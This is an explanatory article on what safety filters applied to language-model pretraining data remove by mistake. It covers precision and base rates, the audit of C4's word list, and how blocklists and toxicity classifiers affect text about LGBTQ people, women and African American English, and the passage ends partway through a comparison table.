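# What safety filters on pretraining data remove besides the hazards they target

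## What does a pretraining filter do, and when is a removal a mistake?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents, called the corpus, and after each batch they adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to improve its predictions. Most of the text usually comes from the web, and there is far too much for anyone to read. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) worked with about 500 million documents in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, even though their research models were small. A shorter phase, post-training, then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them.

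Many developers use pretraining filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove text from a corpus before a model trains on it. The documents a filter removes make up the removed set. Some safety filters target offensive text, meaning hate speech, abuse and sexual content. Others target knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both kinds also remove text that has legitimate uses. For example, filters against pornography have reduced the amount of LGBTQ+ text and African American English in corpora, as Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) note in *Toxicity of the Commons*.

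### Why developers filter before training

The alternative is to let the model learn everything and suppress the unwanted part afterwards. Developers can train the model to refuse, or they can apply "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model until it does badly on a chosen subject. Such suppression tends to be easy to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on a corpus without text related to biological threats, then tried to teach them the subject. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.

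Filtering may make knowledge harder to bring back, though it doesn't rule out its return. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained a model of about a billion parameters on the rest. They then measured how much medical text the model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. About 100,000 tokens were enough, roughly 0.0005 percent of the amount in pretraining. Adding an unlearning method to the filter raised the figure only to 150,000. This measure may reflect familiarity with the style of medical papers as well as medical knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used test questions, so the two results are compatible.

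The argument also fits weapons knowledge better than offensive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works durably on precise facts, which a model can learn from only a few documents. Abusiveness, by contrast, is a tendency that a model can show without knowing any particular facts.

### The kinds of filter

The simplest safety filter is a blocklist, a list of words that get a document removed or sent for a second check. C4, a widely used web corpus, was filtered with one. A blocklist takes little compute because it only matches strings, but string matching can't distinguish between a word's meanings. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found that the word "bitch" appeared many times and always referred to a dog or another animal. A list broad enough to catch nearly everything on a topic also flags a lot of text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026),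 in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted a corpus nearly free of writing about AI, and their list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. They regarded it as a research tool, probably unsuitable for a production model.

A second method drops pages whose web addresses appear on published blacklists. The FineWeb corpus and the training data for Meta's Llama 3 models were both filtered this way. Blocking addresses can remove a lot of pornography, but it does little about an abusive comment on an otherwise ordinary site.

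Toxicity classifiers are models trained to score how hateful, obscene or abusive a text is, using labels from people or, often lately, from another language model. They can use context, which a word list cannot, but they become unreliable on text unlike their training examples. Arnett and colleagues tried one on old books and newspapers and found that it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". This general kind of filtering is still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scrubbing personal data and automatically removing "not safe for work" content.

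Weapons filters can use the same method with a different target. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a classifier to score each document for harmful CBRN content and removed those that scored above a cutoff (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*).

Developers also combine filters. In a sequence, a first stage that needs little compute picks out candidates and a more careful second stage judges them, as when O'Brien and colleagues passed documents containing listed biological terms to a classifier. A document must fail both tests to be removed, so the sequence removes fewer harmless documents but misses more hazardous ones. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, instead scored each document with two classifiers and kept the higher score, so either one could flag it, because their priority was to miss nothing.

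Safety filters are different from quality filters, which typically keep documents that resemble some reference text, such as Wikipedia, and discard the rest. Quality filters can remove far more. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran several filters over samples of web text and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. For Western men, a commonly used word list removed 2.3 percent of mentions, and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than half a percent. Two quality filters removed 15.1 and 44.6 percent. So when some kind of writing is scarce in a finished corpus, the safety filter may not be the main cause.

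### Precision, recall and the threshold

Each document either contains the hazard the filter targets or doesn't, and the filter either removes or keeps the document. This gives four counts: true positives (TP, hazardous and removed), false positives (FP, harmless and removed), false negatives (FN, hazardous and kept) and true negatives (TN, harmless and kept).

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of removed documents that really contain the target.
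- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of documents containing the target that the filter removes.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless documents that the filter removes.

Researchers often report F1 as well, which combines two of these into one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A classifier gives each document a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which documents are removed. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false-positive rate, and can't reduce either. When O'Brien and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.5 to 0.0105, the share of documents removed from the data for the last stage of pretraining rose from about 2 percent to about 5 percent.

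Longer harmless documents are also more likely to be removed by mistake. Classifiers read long documents in chunks, and both Maini and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues judge a whole document by its worst chunk. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, a harmless document of twenty chunks has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, of being removed.

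### Why rare hazards make for low precision

Suppose 1 percent of a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, or 10,000, are hazardous. A filter with 98 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate removes 9,800 of the hazardous documents and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 9,800 / 59,300, or about 17 percent, so about five of every six removals are mistakes.

In general, if *p* is the share of hazardous documents (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

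precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the same filter and the same million documents, only the base rate changes in this table:

| Hazardous share of corpus | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 98,000 | 45,000 | 69% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 49,500 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

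In the lower rows, the number of harmless documents removed hardly changes, while the number of hazardous documents that might justify those removals falls. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent before even half the removals were correct.

The top row also shows why to distrust precision figures from balanced test sets. Researchers often test on sets with many hazardous examples because they would otherwise have too few to measure recall. A filter with 95 percent precision on such a set may have 2 percent precision on the web, where hazardous documents are much rarer.

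Minder and colleagues ran the classifier published by Maini and colleagues over a large web corpus, and it put about 1 percent of documents in its worst class, "severe". They then used a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to rescore 975 of these documents. It rated 2.7 percent of them severe and 61 percent benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, chemical safety sheets, spam and source code. If the sample is representative, some 97 percent of the "severe" labels were wrong, even though the false-positive rate for this class was just under 1 percent, much better than in the worked example. The exact figures deserve some caution because a model did the rescoring, not human readers. Still, the result is unsurprising, because Maini and colleagues had enriched the classifier's training data with 9,000 texts from toxic sources alongside 30,000 ordinary web documents,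 and had tuned it for recall.

A test set and a corpus differ in their harmless documents as well as in their base rates. O'Brien and colleagues tested their word list on a set in which about 36 percent of documents were hazardous, and measured 44 percent precision and 98 percent recall, which means the list flagged about 69 percent of the harmless documents. On the web corpus it flagged only 8.4 percent of all documents. The test set was much harder because its harmless part consisted largely of biology papers and of web pages that the list had already caught. So one cannot simply use a test set's false-positive rate in the formula with a new base rate.

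Chen and colleagues' best classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 on synthetic documents written by language models. But when they used it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly better on questions about weapons-related knowledge than a model trained without filtering. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The safest way to learn a filter's precision on a given corpus is to read a sample of the documents it removed.

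### Three kinds of loss

A removal is wrong when the text does not contain what the filter targets. Maini and colleagues give examples from language models they tried as safety scorers, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. One model gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure"; the article had opened with a joke about the sun. Another gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for "illegal activity". These scores are clearly wrong, and a better classifier would fix them.

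How many removals count as mistakes depends on how broadly the target is defined. In the audit by Minder and colleagues, the "severe" label had a precision of 2.7 percent when only severe documents counted as correct, and 39 percent when mildly unsafe ones counted too.

Dual-use text, by contrast, does contain the targeted knowledge, but it also has legitimate uses. A paper on how a virus evades the immune system may help a vaccine developer and, conceivably, someone who wants to cause an outbreak. If the filter targets that kind of knowledge, it has classified the paper correctly, and a more accurate classifier would also remove it. The removal still loses useful knowledge. Whether it is a mistake depends on how much the knowledge would have helped each kind of reader, which the ratios above do not measure.

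Filters mostly remove whole documents, so they also remove some text that is neither hazardous nor dual-use, and this loss is never counted as an error. For example, a children's hospital might publish a 3,000-word page on botulism that covers symptoms, the risk of honey for infants, treatment and recovery, with 150 words on how a terrorist group once tried to produce the toxin. A weapons filter flags that passage and removes the page. An evaluation that counts documents would score this as a correct removal, even though 95 percent of the removed words are paediatric advice. In real corpora, the share of a document that falls outside its classified topic can be substantial. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that only about half the tokens in documents classified as medical were themselves medical.

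The third loss is that writing by or about a group makes up a smaller share of the data left after filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier treat this underrepresentation as a harm separate from hostile portrayal. It can happen even when every removal is correct. If abusive pages mention women more often than other pages do, a perfect filter against abuse will lower women's share of the people mentioned in the corpus.

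A filter that removes a lot of text does not necessarily lower a group's share of what remains, so both the size of a removal and the direction of its effect need checking. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, women made up 21.5 percent of the mentions of named people. The word list removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and by their figures it would lower women's share to about 21.2 percent. The harsher of the two quality filters removed over 40 percent of all mentions, but it removed mentions of men at a higher rate, so women's share would rise to nearly 25 percent.

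## What did the word list used for C4 remove?

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is useful for studying what a blocklist does because anyone can download it with or without its list applied. Engineers at Google built it to train a language model called T5, as *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive that produces about 20 terabytes of web text each month, and took the text from April 2019. Most of it was menus, error messages, duplicates and other unwanted text, so they wrote some simple rules to clean it.

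The rules kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", and pages with a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose. They also dropped pages that a language detector rated less than 99 percent likely to be in English. When a run of three sentences appeared more than once, they kept only one copy. Another rule dropped every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". About 750 gigabytes of text remained.

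Raffel and colleagues removed offensive language, placeholder text and source code because they thought such text was unlikely to help with the tasks they wanted T5 to do, such as translating and summarising. They used the list to define what counted as offensive.

### A list written for a search box

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock image company whose staff used it to keep certain words out of autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) acknowledges in its introduction that the choice of words is subjective and gives the test the staff applied: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That is a sensible question for a search box, where an overcautious entry only makes someone type a whole word, but in a corpus filter the same entry deletes pages that contain the word.

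The English list has about 400 entries. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe them in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) as overwhelmingly words related to sex, with a handful of racial slurs and white supremacist terms. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the list over samples of web text, the words that matched most often were also associated with pornography, such as "sex".

The C4 team used a word list made for another purpose. In an interview for *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (Orr, 2023), one of the creators said that none of the nine engineers working on T5 was "the dataset person". The creator said the team was reluctant to impose its own view of good web content, and Google would not have let it publish its own exclusion list, so a ready-made public list was "the best bad option". The creator called the loss of text by and about marginalised people "somewhat expected but not intended".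 This is one person's recollection, three years after the event, but it explains why nobody adapted the list for filtering C4.

The filter also missed some listed words. Orr cites a *Washington Post* count of more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, although the word is on the list. The filter should have removed them all if it worked as described, and Orr does not explain why they remain.

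### Eight percent of the pages, a fifth of the text

Google's lawyers let the team release code for rebuilding C4 but not the corpus itself, and running the code cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus, published three versions of it and reported the first detailed audit of what the word list had removed in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
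|---|---|---|
| English pages before any other cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All the cleaning rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4, with the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

AllenAI, the research institute that hosts the files, describes the second and third versions as identical except for the word filter. The filter therefore removed about 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens, or 8 percent of the documents and 21 percent of the tokens in the version without it. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens (42 billion / 30 million), compared with about 430 for the pages in C4 (156 billion / 365 million).

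The document counts in the table are rounded, so subtracting them gives only a rough estimate of how many documents the list removed. The *c4* entry in TensorFlow's public dataset catalogue gives exact counts of 393,391,519 training documents without the list and 364,868,892 with it. By these counts, the list removed 28.5 million documents, or 7.3 percent, and their average length was closer to 1,470 tokens. With either set of counts, the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed.

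Part of the explanation is the rule itself. A single listed word condemns a page, so length raises the risk just as it does with a classifier that judges a document by its worst chunk. If each word in some harmless kind of writing has a one in 10,000 chance of being on the list, independently of the others, then

- a page of 430 words has a 4 percent chance of removal,
- a page of 1,400 words has a 13 percent chance,
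- a page of 10,000 words has a 63 percent chance.

The writing is equally clean in all three cases. In real text, a page that uses "sex" once will often use it again, which makes the rise less steep. Subject matter may also contribute, since erotic stories and unmoderated comment threads could well be longer than the average web page. Dodge and colleagues do not report lengths by topic, so their figures cannot separate the two causes.

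Still, the rule must affect long texts most, such as novels, court judgments, theses and interview transcripts, where one quoted obscenity can appear among tens of thousands of other words. Measuring profane words as a proportion of the text avoids this. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German-first model for phones whose developers used the German and English versions of the same list in this way, removing a text only when the proportion exceeded a set limit. However, this method lets through a short burst of abuse in a long document.

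The word list was a small part of C4's cleaning. The other rules had already discarded about 86 percent of the tokens in the English pages, and the list removed another 3 percent of the original total.

### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues drew 100,000 removed documents at random and grouped them by vocabulary. They gave each word in a document a weight, which was high if the word was frequent in that document and rare in the others. They then used the k-means algorithm to group documents with similar weights into 50 clusters. Sixteen of the clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and the care of infants.

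The clustering doesn't establish the list's precision, so the 31 percent figure doesn't mean that the remaining pages, some 20 million, were removed wrongly. Some of the other clusters corresponded to hate speech, which the list was also supposed to catch. A cluster's general subject also doesn't determine what each page in it contains. A cluster with mostly medical vocabulary can include a pornographic story set in a hospital, and a largely sexual one can include advice on contraception. Reading a sample from the whole removed set would have given a better estimate, but Dodge and colleagues did not do this. Their result does show that a large part of what the list removed was about something other than sex.

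Sex education is hard to classify even after reading the page. Removing a page on contraception for teenagers is a mistake if the target was pornography, but it is correct if the target was anything sexual, and the loss is then a dual-use one. Dodge and colleagues describe the target broadly, as "hateful, toxic, obscene, sexual, or lewd content", yet they also count scientific and medical pages among the losses. The C4 team had no definition of the target beyond the list, so there is no official answer.

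The clusters also describe only the make-up of the removed set. If medical pages were 5 percent of that set, for example, the filter would have removed about 1.4 million of them. That would be a serious loss if C4 had kept 2 million medical pages, but a minor one if it had kept 50 million. The audit does not report how many pages on medicine or any other topic stayed, so removal rates by topic cannot be calculated from it.

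The filter removed almost all uses of the listed words themselves. The T5 team built the model's vocabulary, the set of word pieces into which it divides all text, partly from the filtered English corpus. The vocabulary therefore lacks the listed words, and T5 has to split "sex" into "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web corpora at all. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a later corpus that filtered adult material by web address alone, and cites the audit's evidence on legal and medical text as a reason for that choice. The filter banned 4.6 million domains and scored other addresses for suspicious words, but did not apply a word list to the text of the pages.

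### Pages that mention gay and lesbian people

A few months before the audit appeared, Bender, Gebru and colleagues predicted one of its findings. They argued that the list would weaken the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people because it included words such as "twink", a slang term for a young gay man. They credited the observation to William Agnew, who was also one of the auditors.

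To test for this kind of effect, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each pattern they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a mention and a removal:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

This equals the logarithm of P(removal | mention) / P(removal), the rate at which the list removes pages that mention a group divided by the rate at which it removes pages in general. A PMI of zero means the two rates are equal. If the list removed 7.3 percent of all pages but 29 percent of the pages that contained some word, the ratio would be about 4 and the PMI about 1.4, using natural logarithms.

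The words for sexual orientations (lesbian, gay, bisexual, homosexual and heterosexual) had the highest PMI values, above those for racial and ethnic groups. The comparison with race is a little unfair because the patterns match a word in any of its senses. The pattern "blacks?" also matches black shoes, and "whites?" matches white paint, and these ordinary pages pull the PMI of the racial terms towards zero. The word "lesbian" rarely means anything else, so its PMI is less affected.

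A high PMI also doesn't show whether the removals were mistakes. "Lesbian" is common on pornographic sites, so even a perfect filter against pornography would produce a high PMI for it. Dodge and colleagues therefore read random samples of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" and 50 containing "gay". They judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of the excluded pages were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating. If the filter treated a hyphen as a gap between words, it would have removed any page with the phrase "same-sex marriage".

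In these samples, 78 percent of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 64 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were offensive or sexual. Each sample had only 50 pages, so the shares that were neither, 22 percent (11 pages) and 36 percent (18 pages), are imprecise. Their 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 13 to 35 percent and from about 24 to 50 percent, and the difference between the two words could easily be chance.

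These figures are mildly surprising next to the cluster results. Pages about sexual orientation were more likely than others to be removed, but the removed ones seem to have contained the material the list targeted more often than removed pages did overall. The largely sexual clusters held under a third of the removed documents. The two methods differ too much for a firm comparison, but the audit has better evidence that pages about sexual orientation were removed at a high rate than that a high share of those removals were mistakes.

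A word list can remove much of the legitimate writing on a subject even when only a modest share of the pages it removes are harmless. For example, if 22 of 100 removed pages that mention lesbians were harmless, and C4 kept 30 other harmless pages that mention them, the list removed 42 percent of the harmless pages. If C4 kept 2,000, the list removed about 1 percent. Someone would have to read the kept pages as well as the removed ones to know which figure is closer to the truth.

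### African American English

Dodge and colleagues also wanted to know whose writing the list removed. They thought it neither feasible nor ethical to guess each author's identity, so they instead classified each page by its dialect of English, using a model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016).

That model was built from 59.2 million tweets sent in the United States in 2013. Blodgett and colleagues matched each tweet's location to a census area of 600 to 3,000 people and looked up that area's racial and ethnic make-up. They used this to derive four profiles of word frequency, aligned with African American, Hispanic, Asian and White populations. Spellings such as "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about" are far more frequent in the African American profile than in the others. The model estimates how much of a new text fits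 each profile. Dodge and colleagues labelled every page with the profile that fitted best, and treated the Asian-aligned profile as "other".

| Label | Share of pages removed by the list | Share of C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

By these figures, the list removed African American English at nearly seven times the rate of White-aligned English. Moderate errors in the labels would not close a gap this wide, but there are several reasons to treat the 42 percent as approximate.

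A model fitted to tweets may mislabel web pages, which are longer and cover different subjects. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), native speakers read a sample of C4 pages with the African American label and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of them.

Part of the 42 percent may also reflect overlap between the words that mark a page as African American English and the words on the blocklist. The words that Blodgett and colleagues found most typical of the African American profile include respelled swear words, and the blocklist includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves without hostility. A word like that can push a page towards the African American label and also get it removed. The loss is still real for people who write that way, since their pages are removed for a word they use in a friendly sense. But a page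 in African American English that contains no such word would have been more likely to be kept than the table suggests.

The Hispanic figure deserves even less weight. Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what their Hispanic and Asian profiles had captured, because Spanish words had ended up mostly in the Asian one, and they left both out of their further analysis.

The last column of the table shows that only 0.07 percent of C4 is African American English by this measure. The share was already low before the word list was applied, at about 0.11 percent. To estimate that earlier share, start with the 0.07 percent, which is about 256,000 of C4's 365 million pages. If those are the 58 percent that survived the list, there were about 440,000 before it, out of 395 million pages in all.

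Deas and colleagues counted directly, using the same dialect model, and found 447,032 such pages in the version without the list and 280,604 in C4. Their counts confirm that without the list about 0.11 percent of pages, or one in 900, would carry the African American label, compared with one in 1,300 in C4. They also imply that the list removed 37 percent of these pages, a little below the original 42 percent. The list made this kind of writing noticeably scarcer, but most of the scarcity was there already. In RefinedWeb, whose developers applied no word list to the pages, they found a share of 0.12 percent, almost the same as in C4 without its list.

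Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on a corpus filtered with the list to do poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not train any to test this. If they were right about African American English, dropping the list would help only slightly, because the corpus would still contain little of it even with the removed pages restored.

Some of the remaining scarcity must come from what people publish on the open web. Deas and colleagues point out that transcripts of everyday speech, where African American English is most common, are not widely available online. C4's language filter may also contribute. Blodgett and colleagues found that standard language detectors performed worse on tweets in the dialect than on White-aligned tweets, and C4 kept only pages that its detector identified as English with at least 99 percent confidence. The audit could not have detected this effect,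 because even the least filtered version of C4 contains only pages already identified as English.

The punctuation rule may also have removed dialect text, since casual posts and song lyrics often have no full stops. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filtering pipelines on the machine-generated nonsense that some website owners use to trap AI companies' crawlers. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of this text that survived from 16.4 to 91.9 percent. Nonsense pages are a poor substitute for dialect text, but researchers could test the rule directly by running the same dialect count on the version of the corpus from before the rule was applied, which Dodge and colleagues published.

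## Do trained toxicity classifiers remove the same people and topics?

Unlike C4's word list, a toxicity classifier can in principle keep a page about same-sex marriage and still catch an insult that contains no swear word. But classifiers can learn some of the same errors from their training examples, and in the most direct comparison, two of the three classifiers removed women even more disproportionately than the list did.

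### How a classifier learns to distrust a word

Much of the early research on toxicity classifiers' errors used a labelled dataset that Dixon and colleagues released in 2018. According to *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), it has just under 130,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 868 comments in the dataset contain the word "gay" and that 57.4 percent of those are labelled toxic.

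All those labels could be correct. People on these pages may simply have used "gay" as an insult more often than they used it to describe someone. The trouble starts when a classifier treats the word itself as evidence. For a simple classifier that weighs each word separately, Bayes' rule gives

odds(toxic, given the word) = odds(toxic) × P(word | toxic) / P(word | harmless).

Suppose 10 percent of all comments are toxic, so the odds that a comment is toxic are 1 to 9, or 0.11. Among comments with "gay", the odds are 57.4 to 42.6, or 1.35, so the word multiplies the odds by about 12. If the other words in "my brother is gay" are neutral, the sentence gets a score of 0.57, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes it.

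Larger models use the context around words, but they can make the same mistake. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes earlier research in which a classifier built from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, gave too much weight to identity words and too little to the text around them.

Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, also had this problem. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) tested an early version on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, generated from templates and 50 identity words. One measure was the chance that a harmless sentence with a given identity word would be scored as less toxic than a toxic sentence without it. The results were worst for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian", and also poor, though less so, for "transgender" and "heterosexual". The poor result for "heterosexual" suggests that the model had partly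 learned to associate any mention of sexual orientation with toxicity.

To reduce this bias, Dixon and colleagues added harmless comments that contain the identity words. In the example above, about 4,100 more harmless comments with "gay" would lower the toxic share of comments containing that word to 10 percent. A later version of Perspective, built with techniques for reducing this bias, did better on the template test but still made some of the same errors. Template sentences are a severe test because they are short, so one word can dominate the score. A single word has less effect on the score of a long web page, unless the filter scores the page in pieces and uses the worst piece's score for the whole page.

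### Labels that depend on the reader

The labels can also be wrong, for example when an annotator who doesn't speak African American English marks a friendly remark as rude. Deas and colleagues cite research by Maarten Sap and colleagues on racial bias in hate speech detection (2019) and on how annotators' beliefs and identities affect their labels (2022).

Mislabelling is harder to fix than a shortage of harmless examples. If the same annotators label more comments, they will probably repeat the error. Mislabelling is also harder to notice, because the classifier's mistakes count as correct on a test set with the same kind of labels.

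Deas and colleagues found large differences even among readers who know the dialect. They asked three native speakers with a background in linguistics to judge texts from C4, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 on whether a text had features of the dialect, 0.19 on whether a language model could appropriately write such a text, and −0.02 on whether the text reinforced stereotypes. The researchers avoided detailed definitions because they wanted personal views, and this must have lowered agreement. Still, a classifier trained on one of these readers' judgments could look quite inaccurate to another.

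### Seven filters on the same web text

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared word lists, classifiers and quality filters on the same documents. They surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and picked seven filters that they could reproduce:

- two word lists, namely Shutterstock's, which C4 used, and a shortened version of Hatebase, a collection of hate speech terms
- three toxicity classifiers, namely Perspective, profanity-check (used for a corpus called the Pile) and a FastText classifier (used for the Dolma corpus)
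- two quality filters, one trained to favour text like Wikipedia and one to favour text like the pages that Reddit users link to.

The researchers took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 release. They used software to find the names of people in each sample and match them to Wikipedia. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of named people. They then sorted the people by gender and origin using Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

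The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The last column is calculated by dividing the rate for all women by the rate for all men.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
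| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 3.9 |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Quality (Reddit links) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.7 |

The classifiers removed between 0.1 and 0.4 percent of all mentions, compared with 2.6 percent for the Shutterstock list. However, the FastText classifier removed mentions of women at about three times the rate for men, and profanity-check at nearly four times, while the list removed them at less than twice the rate. Because these two classifiers removed so little, they had little effect on the corpus. The FastText classifier, for example, would lower women's share of mentions from 21.46 to 21.37 percent.

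Perspective was close to even-handed, perhaps partly because of the threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier removed a sentence only if Perspective or profanity-check gave it a score of at least 0.8. They did not try other thresholds, and with a lower one Perspective might have removed more text and affected women differently.

The paper concludes that word lists and classifiers always remove women at a higher rate than men. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, because Perspective removed post-colonial men and women at the same rate, and the Hatebase list removed post-colonial men at a higher rate than Western women.

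Western women lost more than post-colonial women under the Shutterstock list and all three classifiers, although the difference for Perspective is negligible. Post-colonial women lost the most only under Hatebase, so marginalisation alone does not explain which groups the filters removed most.

Pornography probably explains much of this. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people mentioned in the flagged sentences. The most common for Western women was "pornographic actor", which was not among their top five in the full samples. "Model" was in the top five for post-colonial women in the flagged sentences, but not in the full samples. Men's occupations were much the same in both. Many of the flagged mentions of women may therefore have come from the sexual text that some of these filters target. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing this text isn't necessarily bad,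 even though it lowers women's share of the corpus.

This explanation fits the word list better than it fits the classifiers. The occupation counts combine all five filters, and the Shutterstock list accounts for about two-thirds of the flags, based on the removal rates in the table. A separate count for each classifier would show whether the threefold and fourfold gaps also come from pornography or from ordinary sentences about women. Stranisci and Hardmeier also did not read a sample of the removed sentences to see how many were harmless.

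These figures probably understate the losses, for two reasons. The researchers ran the word lists and classifiers on single sentences, whereas C4's rule removed the whole page. They also counted only people with Wikipedia entries, so the figures leave out, for example, a page by an unknown lesbian couple about adopting a child.

### How much the filters agree

Replacing one filter with another changes what is removed as well as how much. The most frequent Shutterstock matches were sexual words, while the Hatebase matches included "slave", "blacks" and "dykes". The Hatebase matches also included "married to" and "of white", ordinary phrases that must have produced many mistakes.

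The classifiers differed too. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the FastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged nine in ten of the sentences Perspective flagged, so Perspective mostly picked out a smaller part of the same material. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent, or about 950, of the sentences the FastText classifier flagged. Of the roughly 3,860 sentences that at least one of these two flagged, both flagged about a quarter.

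When two toxicity classifiers overlap little in what they flag, a finding about one may not hold for the other. The low overlap doesn't show which classifier is right, because one may target swearing and the other hatred, and both could be accurate by their own definitions.

Quality filters remove far more text and can change the mix of topics. *AboutMe* (2024) uses websites' descriptions of themselves to study filtering. One of its filters raised the share of sites about cleaning services from 2.2 to 4.3 percent.

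Quality filters are also a poor substitute for toxicity classifiers. The filter trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 45 percent of all the sentences in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, but only 31 percent of those that the word lists or classifiers had flagged as harmful.

### Transgender people, women and Central Americans

Studying named people works poorly for groups whose members mostly appear in text under a general term, such as "transgender". A 2026 audit instead used sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or a region of origin. It compared four pretraining filters with three guardrail models, which are language models that check what a chatbot receives and writes. Developers normally use guardrails after training, but the comparison is relevant because they increasingly use language models to label pretraining text too.

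The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, by the group mentioned. The first four systems are pretraining filters. HateBERT and the Dolma filter are trained classifiers.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
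| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
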